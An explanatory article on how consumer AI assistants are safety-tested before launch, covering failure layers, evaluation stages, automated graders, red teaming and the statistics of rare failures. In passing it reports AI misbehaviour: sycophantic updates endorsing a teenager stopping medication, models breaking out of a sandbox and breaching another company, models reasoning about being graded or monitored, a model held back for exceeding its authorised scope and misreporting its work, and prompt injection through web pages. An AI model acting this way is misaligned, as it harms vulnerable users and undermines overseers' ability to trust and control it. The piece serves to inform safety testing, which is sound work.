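# Safety Testing of Consumer AI Products Before Launch, and Who Is Responsible for Catching Harmful Flaws

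## What is being tested when an AI assistant is prepared for launch?

An AI assistant is a program that responds to requests in everyday language. It explains, drafts text, looks things up and, in newer versions, carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the best known. Their makers change them often. One ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, went through five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before a release, staff and sometimes outside testers test the release candidate, which is the exact version of the model, instructions and software that the company proposes to release to users. They look for answers or actions that could hurt someone, and then someone decides whether to launch.

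The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* argues that public debate about AI safety, which tends to focus on the model alone, confuses the safety of a general-purpose model with the safety of the product people use. The model is one part of that product, but it is the strangest part and the one that makes testing hard.

### How developers train a model

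A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

Developers build the function in stages. In pre-training, they adjust billions of internal numbers until the function predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result can continue a recipe, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers written by people or existing models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model replies to prompts and developers score the replies. These scores, called reward signals, are used in training to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Among other things,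 OpenAI tries to capture in these scores whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

Engineers choose the examples and scores used in training, and the assistant's behaviour results from calculations on them. There is no line of code for "if a teenager mentions his medication, send him to a doctor", so nobody can check the product by looking for one.

### One bad answer, six places it could come from

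Suppose a small company sells a homework helper built on a model it rents from a large AI developer. A fifteen-year-old boy who has been working on an essay for hours tells the helper that he has not slept for two nights, that his antidepressants make him too foggy to study, and that he is going to stop taking them without telling anyone. The helper replies that this sounds like a mature decision and offers him a revision timetable.

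That is dangerous advice, and the transcript alone does not show what went wrong. Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, a lesson for developers, divides such a product into four layers: the model, the safety system, the system message with its supporting text, and the user experience. Dividing it further, into six layers, helps in finding faults.

The trained model is the obvious possible cause. If the people who rated answers during training preferred agreeable ones, reinforcement learning will have made the model more likely to agree in all conversations, including this one. The length of the session may also have contributed. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work less reliably in long exchanges: ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates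 its training.

The fault may lie in the system prompt rather than the model. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message. This company told the model to be encouraging, stick to schoolwork, and keep replies under sixty words. Each instruction is sensible for algebra help, but together they leave little room for telling a boy to talk to his doctor.

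Memory and retrieved text are a third source of context. Many assistants store notes from earlier conversations, or fetch documents, and add them to the text the model receives. If the notes record that a student is writing a play about a boy who gives up his medication, the model may mistake the student's confession that he has stopped taking his own for a line of dialogue. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that a single interaction can shape behaviour long after its context has gone. A missing note can do as much damage as a misleading one. If the model has no record of something alarming the student said in a separate chat on Tuesday, his message on Thursday looks milder than it is. For this reason, OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

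Filters are separate programs that classify messages and replies and block the worst. Microsoft's filters sort content into four severity levels, from safe to high, in categories that include self-harm. A filter set to block "high" will pass a message it has rated "low", and it could give the boy's message that rating because it contains no violent words. OpenAI traced most of its own filtering gaps to classifiers that underestimated the severity of the content.

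The product also includes the ordinary software around the model, called product code, which determines, among other things, which version each user gets. OpenAI (2025) sends users it identifies as under 18 to a more protected version of ChatGPT. If the homework company does the same, and the boy's mother opened the account, he gets the adult version, and tests of the teenage version don't cover what he uses. The non-profit Common Sense Media examined ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, and reported that the platform could "not reliably tell" a user's age, according to WHYY's *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety*. OpenAI disputes that the testing reflects how its safeguards work in practice.

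Serving hardware, the chips and servers that run the model, is the least likely cause in this story, but it can be the cause in other cases. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, which changed Claude's answers even though the model itself had not changed. Such a bug could reverse a piece of advice by dropping the "not" from "You should not stop". Anthropic reported nothing of that kind, and noted that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

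These causes also combine. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes one employee who afterwards pointed to a system message with unintended effects and another who pointed to how the company had used feedback from users. *RADE* (2026) similarly warns that deployed systems can give fluent but wrong answers because the evidence was stale, the system retrieved the wrong memory, or a model update silently changed previously validated behaviour.

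A test result therefore applies to one combination of layers, and a careful tester will ask which one. The answer can be hard to find. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examined a formal safety argument from Google's AI laboratory, could not establish whether "AI model" in that argument meant the language model alone or the model together with its memory, tools and guardrails.

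### Why ordinary software testing carries over only in part

A conventional software test pairs an input with the output it should produce. A tax calculator, for example, must return the right tax for a given income, and once it does, it will keep doing so until someone edits the code. Parts of an assistant can be tested this way, and a program can check every night whether an account with a fifteen-year-old's birth date gets the protected version. The assistant's replies do not fit this pattern, for several reasons.

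The same input can produce different outputs because the software draws each token at random. If a prompt produces a dangerous reply in one run out of fifty, a tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of missing the problem. Bugs can add to this variation. While Anthropic's compiler bug was active, the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as which operations had run just before.

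Testers also cannot list everything that people might type, and the input is the whole conversation rather than just the last message. A question about doses means something different from a nursing student than from someone who wrote an hour earlier that she could not go on. OpenAI concedes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use. It had learned this from an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which showed unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not captured. Because only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring, the company could pause access and write new tests.

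No one has a complete specification of a good answer, either. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, but a written description cannot settle every case, and experts sometimes disagree too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental distress. Clinicians scoring such replies agreed on whether one was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. Disagreement about roughly a quarter of replies makes it hard to test whether a model answers well.

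Finally, a small change can alter behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes an April 2026 study in *Nature* of five models trained to sound warmer and friendlier. The training was aimed at tone, but the models did worse on medical knowledge and more often endorsed false beliefs. A single sentence in a prompt can have a similar effect. In April 2026 Anthropic told its programming assistant, Claude Code, to keep its replies short, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* records a resulting 3% drop on one evaluation. Engineers who change ordinary code can often work out which other parts depend on it and retest those. They can't do this with a model, so the cautious course is to retest everything, though complete retesting isn't feasible.

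### What counts as a harmful flaw

A harmful flaw is a tendency of the released product to give answers or take actions that can injure users or others. Its seriousness depends on how bad the injury could be, how often the product behaves that way, and who is affected.

The harm from rare failures is easy to underestimate, and a failure rate that would be excellent for a spelling checker can be a serious flaw in an AI assistant. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company warned that such rare events are hard to measure and that the figure might change. At that rate, a product with a hundred million weekly users would have 150,000 people showing those signs each week. If it failed one in a thousand of them, 150 people a week would get a bad answer during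 a crisis.

Exposure to an assistant's flaws depends on who actually uses it, even if the company had other users in mind. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025, found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice. Some teenagers will presumably want both from the same chatbot. People who don't use an assistant can also be at risk. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps physicians take clinical notes. The patients never use it, but the notes may contain errors about them.

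Misuse by a determined attacker is a different problem. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses "safety" for undesirable behaviour that harms users or organisations and "security" for adversarial threats. The distinction affects what companies test. In spring 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations, the tests a product must pass before launch, dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, although the company also tested answers about suicide and health. The boy with the essay is asking for approval, and tests designed around malicious users will not cover someone like him. The two problems overlap when an attacker plants false text on a web page and the assistant retrieves it, giving an innocent user bad advice. The effect on that user is much the same whether the cause was malice or carelessness.

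Some faults only lower the quality of a product. In August 2025, another fault at Anthropic put stray Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions and errors into computer code. This was annoying, and expensive for programmers, but not in itself an injury. Whether such a fault is harmful depends largely on how the product is used. In spring 2026, a bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. That could waste a programmer's afternoon, but a similar bug would be a harmful flaw if it made the homework helper lose the boy's mention of two sleepless nights.

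Microsoft met most of these difficulties at once in March 2016, when it released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter. Tay imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American woman, and Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that it would record its conversations to tailor its language to particular people. A related Microsoft chatbot, Xiaoice, had been talking to millions of people in China, apparently without major incident. Twitter users began feeding Tay racist and sexist material almost immediately. Some exploited a function that made it repeat whatever they typed, but Tay also produced other offensive replies on its own. Microsoft withdrew Tay about 16 hours after launch, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

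Microsoft attributed Tay's tweets to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, and it also apologised. Both responses seem fair. The users who provoked Tay were attacking it, but other people read the tweets too, and a public bot that repeats anything on request is flawed even before anyone exploits it. Tay also changed through its conversations, so the version people met soon differed from any version Microsoft had tested before launch.

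### Three meanings of "responsible"

Asking who was responsible for Tay, or for the homework helper's reply, could mean asking who was supposed to catch the flaw, who had the authority to stop the launch, or who is liable for the harm.

Testing tasks are divided by layer, and different firms often own the layers. Microsoft observes that the model and the safety system usually come from the platform and are shared by many applications, while the system prompt and the interface vary between applications. Under this division, the large developer should have tested how its model responds to people in distress, and the homework company should have tested how its own sixty-word limit affects a tired fifteen-year-old. Tasks are even narrower within a firm. Ziems and colleagues point out that the workers who label and rank a model's answers usually apply values that a project manager or client has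 chosen. A rater who was instructed to mark agreeable answers as good therefore did her task when she marked them that way.

Testers can notice a problem without having the authority to stop a launch. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because test results were good and a small group of users had reacted favourably. It later called this the wrong decision.

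On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their daughter to cut down her medication and hide the plan from her doctors. She died in February. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. A court deciding such a case may want to know who tested that version and who approved it, but neither answer alone settles who is legally liable.

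## Which tests does a new version go through, and what can each one see?

Suppose the developer of the model behind the homework helper has finished training an update. In long conversations the new model agrees a little too readily, and it sometimes approves when a teenager says he will stop taking his medication. The developer doesn't know this yet. The update will go through several stages of testing before full release, and any of them might reveal the flaw.

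In May 2025, OpenAI listed its testing stages: offline evaluations, spot checks by staff, safety evaluations, red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new features, and a small A/B test. It also planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers. OpenAI has since added formal checkpoints. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public.

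The table lists the stages in roughly the order a release candidate goes through them. Practices vary by company, and a small update may skip several stages.

| Stage | What goes in | Who or what judges | What comes out | Can it stop the launch? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | A fixed set of stored questions | Answer keys and automated graders | Scores beside the old version's | Only if the company makes that test blocking | Harms nobody wrote a question for |
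| Safety evaluation | Hard cases about self-harm, minors, misuse and so on | Automated graders applying company policy | Share of replies that break no rule | Often | Bad answers that break no written rule |
| Red teaming | Deliberate attacks by people or programs | The attackers, graders and staff | Attacks that worked | Yes, as part of the safety evaluations | Harm to users who are not attacking anything |
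| Spot check | Free conversation | Experienced staff, without a score | Impressions | At OpenAI, yes, by a commitment of May 2025 | Rare failures, and users unlike the staff |
| Staff use | Employees' own work | Employees and monitoring programs | Flags and complaints | Yes, if a safety review follows | Children and people in crisis |
| Shadow mode | Copies of live requests, with all effects blocked | Graders or staff | Differences between versions | If the company makes it a condition | How the user would have reacted |
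| Opt-in early testing | Real tasks from volunteers or partner firms | The volunteers and partners | Comments and bug reports | At the company's discretion | People who would never volunteer |
| Small A/B test | Ordinary use by a small group | The users, through ratings, choices and habits | Averages for each version | At the company's discretion | Harm that the user likes |
| Staged rollout | Ordinary use by a growing group | Staff watching errors and complaints | A choice to continue, hold or roll back | It can halt a launch already under way | Harm that takes weeks to appear |
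| Monitoring | Live use after release | Classifiers, graders and staff | Estimates of how common a problem is | Too late, though it can prompt a rollback | Whatever the classifiers do not recognise |

Developers of the largest models publish some of the results in a system card, a safety report released with a launch. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote cards for big new launches. By August 2026 it also wrote one, *GPT-5.6* (2026), for a change of ChatGPT's default model. That card identifies models by month because ChatGPT received the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex, the company's programming tool, kept the July version. The two versions have the same name but separate test scores.

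### What the published scores measure

In an offline evaluation, a program sends stored prompts to the release candidate and scores the replies, and staff compare the scores with the old version's. OpenAI's prompt sets cover mathematics, programming, chat and personality, among other things. Safety evaluations work the same way, using questions about harm.

These tests can find only the flaws that someone thought to test for. OpenAI had long measured replies about suicide and self-harm, but its standard tests did not cover emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot) or mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide until October 2025. OpenAI also had no separate launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, until it began adding one in May 2025, after the GPT-4o update.

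OpenAI then published scores for the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. A score of 1 means the graders found no violation of company policy in any reply. The score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance, from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health, and from 0.874 to 0.933 for self-harm intent. It rose less for sexual content involving minors, from 0.906 to 0.959, and fell slightly for extremism.

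The 0.273 score comes from test conversations that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 describes as close to a worst case. They are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. This makes them a good test for our too-agreeable update, since the boy also writes after hours of conversation, but a poor guide to how often ordinary users get a bad answer. The score therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT had been failing almost three-quarters of the people who came to it in a mental health crisis.

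The choice of questions also affects the size of the measured improvement. If testers collect conversations in which the old model failed, the old model will almost inevitably score badly on them, and a new model that is no better overall may still score higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this effect in its tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Older models refuse less often in those tests, as OpenAI expected, because attackers designed the prompts to beat them. The October 2025 gains are large enough that real improvement seems likely, but it is unclear how much of them would hold up on new conversations.

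Tests for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, cover more consumer harms. One set contains conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger. Another covers six categories for users under 18: self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods together with dangerous challenges. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and challenges. The October card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), adds a test called MentalHealthBench and another that uses simulated adversarial users. Unlike a stored transcript, a simulated user can press the model further after a careful first reply.

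What a test can detect also depends on which layers of the product it includes. OpenAI runs its general safety evaluations on the model without safeguards, so that filters do not hide the model's weaknesses. It leaves the protections for minors on during the under-18 tests. Neither kind of test includes the homework company's sixty-word limit.

Even a well-chosen test set can give misleading results. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the original test. A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. OpenAI checks the model's written reasoning for signs of this and has found passages about how the model will be graded or monitored. Six days after publishing the card, it added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that the model is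 reliable in other settings.

Scores from different cards are hard to compare. OpenAI warns that its own policies, graders and questions change over time, and it drops tests once they become saturated, meaning that new models score too high for the test to tell them apart. Scores are even harder to compare across companies, which don't all run the same tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, found OpenAI's card for that model thin beside Anthropic's much longer ones and wanted every laboratory to run all the tests that any of them runs. That would at least let a parent or a school compare how two chatbots handle self-harm.

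### How a program grades an answer

There are too many replies for people to read, so automated graders do most of the judging. A grader is usually another language model. It receives the conversation, the reply, a written rule and an instruction to return a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score from 1 to 5. Ordinary software extracts the verdict and adds it to the total. Before relying on a grader, engineers normally run it on examples that experts have already labelled and check how often it agrees with them.

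A test's result depends on the rule being applied as much as on the grader. OpenAI's main measure in October 2025, "not_unsafe", checked that the model produced nothing that company policy disallows. A reply can pass that test and still be cold, vague or useless. If no policy covers praise for stopping medication, a model that tells a user who has stopped "that sounds like a mature decision" also passes.

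A grader that agrees with experts may still give a different verdict when asked again. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 grading tasks, including safety and toxicity. The researchers recorded each grader's first verdict, then tried to change it. They first tried methods that added no new information, such as asking again, adding a random string of 64 characters to the system prompt, or swapping the order of two arguments. These changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model.

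In a second test, the graders faced pushback on their verdicts. Scripted challenges included mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, and a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. The graders changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under these challenges, and 62% to 91% when another model adapted its arguments to their replies. Where the correct answer was known, most of the changes were from right to wrong. A grader's steadiness after trivial edits did not predict its steadiness under pushback. Claude 4.6 Opus, for example, changed only 2% of its verdicts after trivial edits but 44% under sustained pressure.

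The lower range is more relevant to launch tests, because the grader normally answers once and nobody disputes the answer. Even that range probably overstates the problem on easy cases, since the researchers deliberately chose items on which graders were likely to be uncertain. But those items are often the ones a safety team most needs to get right, and the boy's exchange would probably be among them. The higher range matters when companies let one AI system supervise another and the two can exchange messages.

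The study also suggests a fairly cheap remedy. When several models grade the same item, the size of the majority is the best indicator from a single round of grading of which verdicts are likely to change. A company could accept the unanimous verdicts and send the split ones to a person.

Grading is harder when the product is an agent, an assistant that carries out tasks with tools. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a small early error in a chain of actions can grow into a serious one, and they recommend checking the steps as well as the outcome. For example, an agent might delete the wrong folder and then write a polite, accurate final message. OpenAI accordingly grades its agents' actions as well as their replies.

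### Red teaming, and the complaint that nobody agrees what it is

Red teaming is the search for failures that the exam questions do not cover. People still do some of it by hand. Before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, OpenAI used its own red teamers and outside ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026).

Programs now do much of the attacking. OpenAI has trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, to write prompts that break its other models. It uses some of these attacks in training, so a model could learn to resist only those attacks. To address this, half the prompts in Astra's fixed set of attacks came from an attacker that was not used in training. In a harder version of the test, the attacker holds a conversation and adjusts to each reply. When the attacker gets ten attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help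 in any of them.

Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in web pages or documents, up from 96.23%, so the share of attacks that worked fell from about 38 in a thousand to about 2. That improvement matters for a product that reads the web for a user, but it doesn't help the boy with the essay.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think the practice has gone wrong more generally. They report that the field has no consensus on what red teaming should cover, how to organise it or what counts as passing, so it can end up being done for show. Most exercises attack a finished model, mostly in English, and the attackers often know little about law, language or culture outside their own. They think red teaming was originally meant to question a plan before anyone carried it out. They propose testing at two levels, the first of which is the familiar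 attack on the model. The second covers the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, starting with whether the product needs AI at all.

The part of this complaint about method is now weaker, because OpenAI's newer tests use attacks from a separate source, a stated number of attempts and published error margins. That makes them more systematic than a few clever people trying things. OpenAI also now tests the system around the model by having teams of its strongest models try, during training, to escape the isolated environment where it keeps them. Testing only the model still has a practical advantage, because engineers can repeat the same attacks later to check whether a fix has held. Nobody has an equally neat way to score an inquiry into whether the product was a good idea.

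The complaint about scope still stands. A red team of the kind Majumdar and colleagues describe, with a teacher or a child psychiatrist on it, might have looked at the plan for the homework helper and asked what happens when a pupil writes about something other than homework. That question is easy to ask at the design stage, but nobody would think to ask it from looking at the attack scores.

### People who try it first

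Spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks," are the least formal stage. Experienced model designers talk with the release candidate and judge whether its replies seem helpful and respectful. They can notice a change in tone that no test question was designed to measure. But there are few of them, and they know what a good answer looks like, so they may not write the way a tired teenager would.

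Employee testing once meant little more than trying the product at work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then required Astra models to pass evaluations before employees could use them widely as programming agents, and added an initial period of restricted use. Monitoring programs alert people who can stop the work. This arrangement suits agents that might exceed their permissions, but employees doing their jobs are unlikely to reveal much about how the model responds when a fifteen-year-old confides in it.

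Shadow mode tests the new version on real users' requests without showing them its replies. The product code sends each incoming request to both versions, but only the old version answers the user. The software logs the new version's reply, and if the new version tries to send an email or delete a file, the software records the attempt and blocks it. Graders or staff can then compare the two versions' replies.

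The method works well for single requests and for actions, but less well for conversations, because the boy's next message responds to what the old version told him. Testers can see how the new model would reply at each point, but not how a whole conversation with it would have gone, so they may miss a flaw that grows as the user and the model encourage each other over forty messages. Copying private conversations into a test also raises privacy questions that invented prompts avoid. OpenAI's simulation has a similar appeal because it uses more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own internal use of Codex. In that simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

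Early access brings in outsiders who know they are testing. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before release and reported on real uses. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI began with a limited preview, which its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on 26 June. Such partners can reveal a lot about products built on the model. If the homework company were among them, it could try its own system prompt on the update and might find the flaw, though its pupils would not be among the testers.

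### Ordinary users

A small A/B test gives the new version to ordinary users for the first time. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measures show whether people like the update. The boy wants approval and receives it, so he may well give the reply a thumbs-up, which would count the flaw in the update's favour. Averages also hide rare events, since a thousand satisfied users with algebra questions will outweigh him.

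A staged rollout can limit the damage from a flaw that earlier tests missed, provided that someone looks for harm at each step and the steps last long enough for harm to show. But companies also stage rollouts to keep their services stable, and engineers watching for overloaded servers would not notice one dangerous reply about antidepressants. OpenAI said it phased in GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026 for stability, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026).

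After release, developers rely on monitoring. According to OpenAI, offline tests show how a model behaves in near-worst cases, while measurements of live use show how common a risk is and whether users' behaviour is shifting. Since Astra, the company has also monitored the publicly released model for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools.

Monitoring also supplies material for later tests. OpenAI builds its hard safety sets from real conversations, and its test of factual accuracy uses exchanges in which users had flagged an error. GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes on that test as its predecessor. Flagging works only for errors that users recognise. A boy who has just heard that his decision to stop medication is mature has no reason to flag anything, so his conversation would have to reach the next test another way, such as through a classifier that detects talk of stopping medication.

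### When a bad result stops the launch

A test protects users only if the company acts on a bad result. In spring 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mostly to track progress. It then promised to treat these problems, and problems with reliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was staff impressions and the A/B test results looked good.

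Averaging test results can hide a serious weakness. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a release score for agents that combines four marks out of 100, for behaviour in tests, quality of instructions and context, compliance with rules, and the company's control over the agent. An ordinary average of 90, 90, 90 and 30 is 75. Bousetouane instead uses the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four marks multiplied together and comes to about 68. This gives the weak mark more influence, but the three good marks still hide much of the weakness.

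He therefore adds a separate rule. If the agent has a critical safety failure, or breaks another rule on a fixed list, the final score cannot rise above a cap set below the threshold for release:

final score = the lower of (combined score, cap)

Missing evidence also triggers a cap. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the software that calculates this score, so his tests of how well the score predicts failures need independent confirmation. The reasoning about averages does not depend on those tests, because good marks in algebra should not offset a reply in the under-18 set that tells a child to hide an overdose.

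A bad result sometimes stops a release. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. It had become more persistent with difficult tasks, but Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and the behaviours that fell short. The case shows that OpenAI will delay a flagship model over its behaviour as an agent. It is less clear from this case whether a poor score on emotional reliance would have the same effect.

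### A small organisation's tests

Few organisations can train an attacker model or run A/B tests on millions of people. In September 2024, Oak National Academy, a public body that provides teaching materials for schools in England, launched Aila, an assistant that teachers use to plan lessons for pupils aged 5 to 16. Aila runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes how Oak tested it.

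Oak did not consider GPT-4o's built-in filters sufficient for classrooms, so it added four safeguards: detailed instructions in the system prompt, a filter for malicious requests, a separate model that checks Aila's output, and the teacher, who should review everything before pupils see it. The checking model receives neither Aila's instructions nor the teacher's request, so neither can influence its verdict. It scores each part of a lesson from 1 to 5 in several categories. A score below 5 in a "toxic" category, such as encouragement of self-harm, blocks the lesson and ends the session. Oak knew the verdicts were not always consistent and deliberately made the checker oversensitive, accepting that it would sometimes block a harmless lesson.

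Oak's teachers had already written thousands of lessons and labelled the sensitive ones. Before launch, staff ran the checker on those lessons and adjusted it to match the teachers' labels. They also held several red-teaming exercises based on HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests. Clark and colleagues do not report how often the checker and the teachers agreed, so outsiders cannot easily judge how good the match was.

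Teachers' real use then revealed cases that the prepared material had missed. Some of the 45,000 lessons they created after launch covered events more recent than GPT-4o's training data, such as the 2024 American election, and others covered subjects outside the national curriculum, such as outdoor skills. Oak had also generated more than 1,000 sample lessons with Aila to test the safeguards in bulk, but without a teacher's input, these were the most school-appropriate version of each topic. A real teacher could steer the same lesson towards less suitable material.

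The test procedure also had a fault. In the live product, the checker assesses a lesson piece by piece as Aila writes it, but in the bulk tests it received the finished lesson. A lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" might be blocked at the title in live use, yet pass with a warning in the tests, where the full text showed that it was a religious studies lesson for 15- and 16-year-olds about the ethics of such weapons. Oak changed its tests to feed in each lesson in pieces, as the live product does, and added lessons from real teachers to the samples.

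## How many tests does it take to find a rare harmful answer?

Oak tested its safeguards on more than 1,000 generated lessons. Whether that is enough depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose the homework helper's updated model gives a dangerous reply in one of every thousand conversations in which a teenager talks about stopping medication. A tester who tries 1,000 such conversations will see one dangerous reply on average, but has a 37% chance of seeing none.

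If the model fails at rate p, one trial comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| True failure rate | 100 trials | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

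In practice, testers have a clean result from n trials and want to know what failure rates are still possible. They usually find the failure rate p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when p is small it is close to 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

If 1,000 trials produce no harmful answers, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If users then have 10 million conversations of the kind tested, that result is still compatible with up to about 30,000 harmful answers. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a sample of 100,000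 replies. A behaviour has to occur in about 0.003% of replies for the sample to have a 95% chance of containing it.

### A thousand prompts may be fewer than a thousand tests

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conversations users will have. Test writers often save time by writing one sentence with gaps for the age, the drug and the exam, and letting a program fill them in. If the model handles the first version well, it will probably handle most of the others well too, so they add little evidence. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

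effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and r is how strongly results from the same template are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 1,000 prompts from 20 templates and r = 0.2, the effective number of prompts is about 93, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 3%.

Nobody knows r in advance, and small changes in wording can change it greatly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful reply when asked for the best way to spread "xenophobic attitudes". For the worst rewording, which asked for the leading method to encourage "xenophobic stances", the estimate was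 28%. Testing rewordings of a prompt can therefore be worthwhile, since running a single wording thousands of times reveals little about the others.

Testing each prompt only once can miss rare harmful replies. In another experiment, Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when they took one reply per request, always choosing the most probable next token. When they drew 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. Some of those could be mistakes by the automated grader. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. But the same grader found a harmful reply for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, so grading mistakes probably explain only a small part of the Llama result.

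### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad answers and correctly clears 99% of good ones. A company runs it on 100,000 replies, of which 100 (0.1%) are bad. The grader flags 90 of the bad replies and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. That makes 1,089 flags, or about 1.1% of all replies, and only about 8% of them are correct. Anyone who used the flagged share as the failure rate would get a figure about eleven times too high.

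*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction. It uses the grader's sensitivity (the share of bad answers it catches) and its specificity (the share of good answers it clears), which engineers can estimate from replies that people have labelled:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.00089 / 0.89, which is the correct 0.1%. But the result is very sensitive to the specificity. If the grader actually clears 98.9% of good answers and the engineers believe it clears 99%, the corrected rate comes out at about 0.2%, twice the true rate. Estimating the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 good replies labelled by humans. By comparison, OpenAI's clinicians reviewed a little over 1,800 replies in 2025. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*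 (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the labelled set is small.

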